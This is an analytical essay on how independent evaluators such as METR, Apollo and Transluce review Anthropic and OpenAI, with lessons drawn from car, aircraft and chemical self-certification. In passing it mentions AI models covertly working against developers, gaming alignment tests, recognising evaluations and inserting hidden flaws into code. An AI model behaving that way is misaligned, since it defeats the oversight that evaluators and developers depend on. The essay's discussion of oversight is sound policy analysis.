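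Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the company's redactions. METR considered their scope, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced those reasons against the public interest, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with Anthropic. The redactions were fairly small and mostly concerned how Anthropic trains its models. METR thought they were justified and named the only ones that had mattered to its assessment.

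In two later reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the argument for it. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.

The second review, published in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and had relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was little use as evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and such answers tend to be unreliable. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have disagreed with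 Anthropic's conclusion.

METR was reassured partly by what had happened since the launch. By March, the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and by May there were no public reports that it had automated research in any important field. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that the model was safe, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had enough reason to think so at launch.

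The terms of these reviews left Anthropic with a lot of control. Anthropic could redact any part of a review published as late as October 20, 2026, or veto it entirely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that its feedback led to only minor changes, none of them to their conclusions. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, under terms the two sides agreed on before the company announced a more open arrangement.

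### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face incident had alarmed the field, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training of models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

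On September 12, Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker than Altman's or Amodei's, because a company could keep it by hiring an auditor and giving it far less access than an employee has.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. In October, Anthropic added METR and said it was also working with SecureBio, the maker of the Virology Capabilities Test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team received company equipment, workspace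 and access to internal tools. METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information, and it used that right extensively in METR's first assessment under the new terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss,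 though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

METR's deeper access therefore gave readers a better-informed conclusion but less of the evidence behind it. In 2025, readers could follow most of the argument. A year later, they had to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR said often had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because news of one laboratory's progress can push another to hurry, but the public cannot tell whether that reason justified every redaction.

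In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the standards of financial auditing would probably require METR to withdraw. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

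The May and November reviews are evidence that METR's ties do not prevent it from criticising Anthropic, though they cannot show whether it would have been harsher without those ties. The stronger objection is that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor and must change its conduct if the supervisor orders it to, whereas METR can only publish its findings, subject to redaction.

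### OpenAI's pilots and Altman's pledge

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

| Organisation | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date |
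| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training |

The assessors have some freedom within these tasks. METR, for example, can set its own priorities, but only for the training run that the two sides selected. Apollo will test four specific claims, including that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' control. A list like this makes the work manageable, but it also steers the assessors towards dangers already identified.

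Goodfire is the least like an independent assessor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

Transluce and Apollo published their terms in some detail, so readers can compare them with those of METR's work at Anthropic:

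| Assessment | Access | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review published on October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR inside Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Any non-public information |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Agreed material on training, tests and internal use, for six people over four months | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
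| Transluce inside OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

In the last three cases, the evaluator can tell readers when redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list the access it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how that affected its findings. Such a list would be useful even to readers who can't follow the evidence, because they could still understand a refusal.

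Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about that model. This is a serious limitation, because the main argument for embedding evaluators is that they can catch dangers before a model is released. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a problem should at least reach people who can act on it. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. OpenAI had to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

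OpenAI also restricts what assessors can learn from its employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with them. Apollo cannot publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

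There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and outsiders can hold OpenAI to a formal statement. It is harder to defend making assessors bring in OpenAI before they listen to an employee who was not on the list. Someone who wants to report a problem quietly would have good reason not to approach the assessors.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Von Arx thought only two of the four organisations could really talk to staff, and objected that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

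The pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo calls its own work a pilot *towards* embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilots fall short, but is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to. He finds it plausible that the pilots satisfy the White House Accord, which OpenAI cited without mentioning Altman's pledge. OpenAI may still keep the pledge. It and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

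Some evaluators have tried to set common terms to avoid negotiating each point with each company. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for evaluators' work, and Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions it had at OpenAI. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

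### Who pays the evaluator

METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use significant amounts of free computing from the companies, provided as tokens for running their models. METR's *Updates* show that it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, so an evaluator can get substantial money from other sources. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot with OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment.

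Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither exists yet. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

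Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has practical knowledge of how businesses use the models. But this also makes Accenture a second-party assessor in ISO's terms, not a third-party one. A critical report could damage a supplier that Accenture's own business partly relies on, as well as a client that pays it.

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much such relationships can matter. Industrial plants there had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

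Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

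The trial tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. An AI evaluator that refuses the company's money, as METR does, reproduces only one part of the new system. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that offends a company may not get access to its next model. The auditors in Gujarat also knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Few people could repeat METR's work at Anthropic, because they would need the same access. The dishonesty under Gujarat's old system shows a risk for AI evaluation, but it doesn't predict how much dishonesty to expect, because AI evaluators care more about their reputation for safety work than a typical pollution auditor might.

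### How much assurance an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes a way to compare outside reviews. It defines an audit as rigorous verification of a company's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and trust much of what the company tells them. At higher levels, they see more of the company and rely less on its word. AAL-4 calls for continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

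The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's 2025 review was careful, but it was near the bottom of this scale because it relied heavily on documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. Evaluators who can pull records from a company's systems themselves should be able to give more assurance. No current arrangement is close to AAL-4, since the company can still decide which systems and employees the evaluators can reach.

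A higher level of access does not help if there is nothing definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Accountants can check balance sheets because companies prepare them by common rules, but AI companies do not make standard safety claims. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, either. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to game such tests.

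Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The argument applies most strongly to judgements about overall risk. Evaluators can already check simpler facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it described or whether its filters were switched on. Anthropic's filters had not been switched on for its contractors' conversations. Cotra would prefer to make the evidence public so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards, but this would be hard to reconcile with the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment.

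### Whether companies act on the findings

No company in these arrangements has promised to fix what an evaluator finds. To see what happens in practice, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, they count 1,120 distinct findings and class 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

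Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

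These figures do not show that companies ignored 86% of the serious findings. A company may repair a safeguard quietly because describing the repair would help attackers get around it. It may have already known about the problem, or fixed it in the next model without mentioning the outsiders who reported it. It may have investigated and concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the finding was mistaken. The public knows about Anthropic's changes to its 2025 risk report partly because METR chose to publish how many issues it had raised.

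The gap between what companies do and what they document could be large. If companies act on a share *f* of findings, and document and attribute a share *d* of those actions, the study will find a response to *f* × *d* of them. It found one for 25 of 179 findings, or 14%, which is compatible with very different conduct:

| Share of actions that companies document and attribute | Share of findings they act on |
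|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

The study cannot establish which row is closest to the truth, and a regulator or customer who relies on public documents cannot tell either. The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, as in industries such as food, drugs and finance. An evaluator that kept its access after publishing could repeat the test and report whether the problem was still there, without the company having to describe its repair to anyone else.

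## Self-certification in cars, aircraft and chemicals

Companies in older industries also vouch for their own products, and investigators and researchers have had decades to study how well this works. In each of the four cases below, the company does most of the testing. The cases differ in who writes the standard, who checks afterwards and what happens when a company makes a false claim.

| Case | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who checks afterwards | What a false claim costs |
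|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars | Federal government | The carmaker | The government, using cars it buys | A recall, and a penalty for each vehicle |
| Self-assessments of automated vehicles | The government suggests topics, and developers set their own criteria | The developer | Nobody, as a rule | Nothing under the programme itself |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Federal government | Boeing, whose employees also approved some of the work for the government | Federal government | Prosecution and compensation |
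| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The chemical industry's trade association | The member company | Nobody outside the industry | Very little |

### US carmakers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, writes safety standards for brakes, tyres, seat belts and much else. The law requires each standard to be practicable and to use objective terms. A carmaker must certify that a car meets every applicable standard before selling it in the US. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that the agency does not certify cars or approve them in advance. The maker must use "reasonable care" in certifying, so a maker that had done no tests or analysis would struggle to defend its claim.

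NHTSA has checked these claims since 1968. Each year it buys a selection of vehicles from ordinary dealerships, so makers cannot prepare special cars for the test, and sends them to independent laboratories. It also takes equipment at random from factories, warehouses and shops. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of the testing programme, the agency samples this way so that the products it tests represent what consumers can buy.

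The agency publishes the step-by-step procedures its laboratories follow, and a maker can run the same tests beforehand. It advises makers to test more strictly. The published procedures can be milder than the standards, so a car may pass the tests without meeting the standards.

When a car fails a test, the maker can inspect it, review the calibration of the instruments and question the laboratory's staff. NHTSA's engineers then analyse the data. If the evidence is strong, the agency opens a formal investigation and tells the maker to expect a recall. A maker that refuses to recall the car can argue its case at a public hearing, but the head of NHTSA makes the final decision.

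The penalty can reach $27,168 per violation. Each vehicle counts as a separate violation, so a thousand non-compliant cars could cost a maker $27 million. The maker must also notify owners and usually has to fix the cars for free.

Because NHTSA tests only a sample, these costs have to be high to deter cheating. If a carmaker could save $10 million by fitting a weaker part, and NHTSA had a 5% chance of catching it, cheating would pay financially unless detection cost the company more than $200 million. At the same 5% chance of detection, California's maximum fine of $1 million for breaking an AI safety framework would deter only breaches worth less than $50,000 to the company, though bad publicity would add to the cost.

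Many recalled cars are not repaired. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* gives a completion rate of 67% for recalls between 2010 and 2014. Unusual designs can also be hard to test. In a notice on its enforcement policy, NHTSA (2020) confirmed that makers need not design cars to suit the official test procedures. For example, a laboratory could not follow a procedure that requires turning the steering wheel on a vehicle that has none. The maker could still certify that vehicle, but NHTSA would need another way to check the claim.

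### Self-assessments of automated vehicles

An automated vehicle must meet the ordinary car standards, but in 2019 NHTSA had no standard for how well such a vehicle drives itself. Its 2017 guidance instead listed 12 safety topics, including cybersecurity, data recording and methods of validation. NHTSA invited developers to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment describing how they handled each topic. Developers choose the format, and NHTSA does not approve the assessments.

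NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that a self-assessment takes about 600 hours and costs a company roughly $70,600. A careless developer can write one for about the same price as a careful developer, so the document is a weak signal of safety. Even at that price, only 27 of the 59 developers that NHTSA had identified had published anything by October 2024. Four of the 27 links no longer worked, and two led to web pages with no structured assessment.

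NHTSA does not seem to have followed the self-assessments closely. It wrote that it knew of no company that had updated its full self-assessment, but Aurora (2022), a developer of self-driving trucks, had called its own document a third edition. NHTSA's index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, still listed Apple in August 2026, two years after Apple gave up on building a car.

The main official review followed a crash on March 18, 2018, when a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the vehicle had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The operator who was supposed to monitor it was distracted. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or corporate safety plan. It had cut operators per vehicle from two to one and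 rarely checked whether they were paying attention.

Uber published its self-assessment more than seven months after the crash. An earlier assessment might not have exposed these problems, because NHTSA's guidance only encouraged developers to "consider" whether monitoring the operator was reasonable. A developer could have addressed the topic and still decided against monitoring.

By the end of 2019, 16 developers had published self-assessments, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB found that the documents varied considerably in detail and in the topics they covered. Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, later said that some were technical and some were "marketing brochures", according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* concludes that the self-assessments have "a very limited benefit"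 because they are voluntary and NHTSA does not evaluate them.

The board recommended that NHTSA require self-assessments before road tests and evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) declined, saying it knew of no consensus among developers on how to judge the information. AI evaluators face this difficulty too. The board had already acknowledged that there was no standard measure of how well a vehicle perceives its surroundings, but it argued that NHTSA could still judge a developer's safeguards as a whole, including its supervision of operators. In NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the board classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable and criticised its willingness to "let manufacturers and operational entities define safety".

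Four years later, the self-assessments were still voluntary. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, objected that developers did not have to say how they would share the crash and mileage data outsiders would need to test their safety claims. NHTSA replied that changing the contents of the self-assessments was outside the scope of its routine renewal of the programme. Some states may consider self-assessments when deciding on testing permits, which gives official weight to claims that no federal official has checked.

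An accident in Las Vegas shows how such a claim can fail. To import an automated shuttle, its operator told NHTSA that trained attendants would be positioned to take control if necessary. The shuttle had a minor crash on its first day of service, and the NTSB found that the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller. A short inspection could have revealed this beforehand.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

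The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of an airliner before airlines can fly it, so Boeing did not formally certify the 737 MAX itself. But the FAA has long delegated much of the detailed work to manufacturers' employees, partly because it has too few engineers to do it all. At Boeing, these employees are called authorized representatives. They examine designs and test results and decide on the FAA's behalf whether these comply with its rules. Like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, they are paid by the company whose work they judge.

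On the 737 MAX, the delegated work came to include safety assessments of MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings triggered the software. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

The Transportation Department's Inspector General found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process had gaps. FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing aircraft model, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA accepted all 14 of the Inspector General's recommendations, but it still lacked thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approved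 designs, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

The problem with adding new technology to an existing design is relevant to AI because both Anthropic and the EU's Code of Practice let a comparison with an earlier model replace some testing. A reviewer who concentrates on the similarities can miss the one new component that matters.

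Democratic majority staff on the House Transportation Committee blamed people more directly. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) lists faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) adds that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

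The staff also found that authorized representatives had failed to pass on information that could have improved safety. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to recognise and respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, whereas federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four. Business Jet Traveler reported that Boeing did not share this result with the FAA or its customers, and was not required to. The committee argued for a duty to disclose such results.

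In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading FAA officials about MCAS. Boeing settled for more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Penalties this large should deter a company that expects its claims to prove false. They are less likely to deter engineers who believe a faulty assumption, or managers under pressure who expect nothing to go wrong.

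Manufacturers' employees did certification work for decades while flying became much safer, so the two crashes do not prove that delegation fails in general. On the 737 MAX, the flow of information from Boeing to the FAA failed. The FAA had the authority to demand more but did not know what it was missing. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are outsiders, so they should be freer to criticise than Boeing's representatives were. But they too depend on the company to show them what matters, and unlike the FAA, they cannot stop a release.

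### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies wanted to restore public trust and avoid stricter regulation. In 1988, the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. They reported their own progress to the association. In the programme's early years, no outsider had to verify these reports, and the association did not expel companies that fell behind.

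Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members polluted less. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), they used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size in the same line of business. This kept plants from looking bad just because they were large or in a dirtier branch of the industry.

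Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. After it began, its members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied the question again in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data up to 2001 and a statistical method designed to account for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But both studies use figures that the plants reported themselves. If Responsible Care led members to measure their releases more thoroughly, members would look dirtier than non-members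 that polluted just as much.

*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, did find a benefit, estimating that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 participating plants, a reduction of more than two thirds. This may be because an accident damages a company's own plant and injures its staff, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. AI companies may likewise try harder to prevent failures that would hurt their own business than those that would mainly harm the public.

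*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined whether a legal threat makes self-regulation work better. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

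Facilities were more likely to keep this promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but also when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. A facility that signs up under threat may mainly want to end the threat. Facilities with poor compliance records, where regulators most needed the approach to work, were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can supplement ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

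### How AI compares

The government sets the standards for cars and aircraft, and they apply to every maker and change slowly. An AI company writes its own safety framework and can revise it, so the framework is more like an automated vehicle developer's self-assessment than a carmaker's certificate. California has gone further than NHTSA by making such documents compulsory and penalising false statements, but it has not adopted the other half of the NTSB's proposal, that officials judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

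Slow-changing standards would work less well for AI than they do for brakes. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. A car's certificate doesn't need this, because the brakes usually stay as the maker designed them after the car leaves the factory.

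Regulators can also repeat a test more easily on cars than on AI models. A regulator can buy access to a public AI model much as NHTSA buys a car, but it cannot buy the version without safeguards or a model that the company uses only internally. To test those, it needs the company's cooperation or a legal right to demand access. Publishing the test does less harm with cars, too, because a carmaker that redesigns its brakes to pass gives drivers better brakes, whereas a model trained on published questions may improve only on those questions.

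Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully applied pollution controls only during them. Researchers helped expose this in the 2010s by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so investigators could find the code and the people responsible. An AI model, however, may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it.

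Aircraft crashes are public, and investigators can usually recover the flight data. Pollution is harder to see, and King and Lenox could study it only because federal law made plants publish what they released. The public will see California's AI incident reports only as anonymous summaries, so researchers could not use them to compare companies that keep their promises with those that don't.

Public incident reports would still need careful interpretation. Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that crash counts do not measure risk without data on how much the vehicles drove, and where. A fleet with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has twice as many crashes as one with 10 crashes in a million miles, but only a fifth of the crash rate. Several reports may also describe the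 same crash. For AI, the equivalent of mileage might be the number of conversations or hours of independent work, broken down by type of task.

Some AI failures may never be discovered. Someone who used a model to plan an attack has strong reasons to hide it, and a flaw that a model inserted into its developer's code could look like an ordinary mistake. Once a company knows of a problem, it can often act faster than a carmaker, because it can change or withdraw a model on its own servers for all users at once, though it can't do this with copies that people have already downloaded. The American system for cars also relies on finding some defects only after they have injured people. That approach is much worse for the disasters that AI safety frameworks cover, since the first failure could kill thousands.

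## When a company's own evaluation can replace an independent one

Regulators and buyers often have to choose between accepting a maker's claims about its product and requiring an outside assessment. Standards bodies publish advice on how to choose, and most of it applies to AI even though it wasn't written with AI in mind.

### How standards bodies choose

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises American government agencies on these choices. Its guide *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains that a supplier's declaration generally suits products that would do little harm if they failed to meet requirements. A declaration can also work where there are suitable penalties for selling bad products or ways to remove them from the market. Outside certification can give more confidence because the certifier must be free of commercial and financial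 pressure.

The American National Standards Institute's web page *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* adds that companies' own declarations suit an industry that changes quickly and has a history of compliance. The AI industry changes quickly but lacks that history. Most safety frameworks are too new to have much of a record, and xAI broke its clearest rule within a week of publishing it.

A second NIST guide, Carnahan and Phelps's *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (2018), tells agencies to decide on a "confidence point", which is how sure they need to be that products meet the requirements, given the harm if they do not and the cost of proving that they do. The guide gives no formula, so agencies have to use their judgement. It offers ten questions to help, such as whether there are scientific methods for checking and whether the threat of lawsuits deters bad products.

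Cost and secrecy can be reasons for or against relying on a company's own evaluation. After hackers reached federal agencies through SolarWinds software in 2020, NIST advised agencies to accept software makers' own statements about secure development unless the risk called for more, partly because outside checks cost money and could expose intellectual property (Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022)). But *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audits in nine industries and found that government was more involved where checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. It was also more involved where risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm.

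The severity of the harm probably explains much of the difference. An expensive check is not worth the money if a failure would be a nuisance. If a failure could kill many people, someone with authority has to check, because the expense and secrecy prevent ordinary buyers from doing it themselves. Stein and colleagues describe what regulators do but did not measure how well it works.

### Conditions for AI

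These criteria suggest seven conditions under which a company's own evaluation could replace an independent one. They apply to each claim separately, so a company might meet them for one sentence of a system card but not the next. The more serious the harm, the more conditions a claim needs to meet.

The company must not have written the standard alone. Otherwise, even if the company tests honestly and outsiders confirm the results, the model can still be dangerous because the standard was too low. ISO and UNIDO, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, also warn in a handbook against subjective requirements such as "of adequate strength". OpenAI's statement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk is similarly subjective. Gallagher points to accounting as an alternative. An expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for American companies'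 accounts, and a federal regulator oversees the board.

The company must also choose its tests and pass marks before it sees the results. If it meets every other condition but not this one, its published scores may all be accurate and repeatable, but it may have left out less flattering ones.

Outsiders must be able to reproduce the company's results. UNIDO's handbook says that a maker, a buyer and an independent body should all be able to apply the same standard, and that a test's description should state how accurate the test is. If outsiders can't reproduce the results, a misconfigured test can go unnoticed for years, because only the people who made the mistake can find it.

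A company's own evaluation can replace an independent one only if people could notice and reverse the harm caused by a wrong result. Otherwise, the mistake may go undetected or be discovered too late. A company can quickly withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot take back instructions that the model has already given to a terrorist. Meeting the other conditions does little to make up for failing this one, because even a careful and honest company will sometimes be wrong.

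A company's own evaluation can replace an independent one only if the company has a duty to correct the problems it finds. Otherwise, it could publish an alarming result and keep selling the product. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a template for EU product laws, requires manufacturers to fix, withdraw or recall a product if they have reason to believe it does not meet legal requirements. If the product is dangerous, they must also tell the authorities immediately. California's SB 53 has no equivalent. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company which finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has no duty under the law to reduce it, unless the company's own framework promises to do so.

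Employees who report problems must have protection. They may be the only people who know that a colleague dropped a failed test or that a monitor was switched off. SB 53 requires employers to tell staff about their protections and large developers to keep anonymous whistleblowers informed about what happens next, according to *More on SB 53*. Hamid Ekbia, who directs a policy institute at Syracuse University, objects that the law puts the burden on whistleblowers instead of holding companies accountable (Munoz, 2025, *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*). The criticism is fair, because a whistleblower has to recognise the problem and then risk a career to report it. If this protection alone were missing, outsiders could still check the published results but would be unlikely to hear about the unpublished ones.

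Finally, a false claim must cost the company more than the company gains from it. Otherwise, a company can appear to meet every other condition and treat the occasional fine as a business expense.

### When honesty pays

The reasoning about carmakers who cheat applies to AI companies too. Suppose a company would gain *G* from a false safety claim, for example by launching a model sooner. The probability that someone detects the lie is *d*. If that happens, the company pays a fine, *F*, and suffers other losses, *R*, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Its expected loss is *d* × (*F* + *R*), so honesty pays if

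*d* × (*F* + *R*) > *G*, or equivalently *F* + *R* > *G* / *d*.

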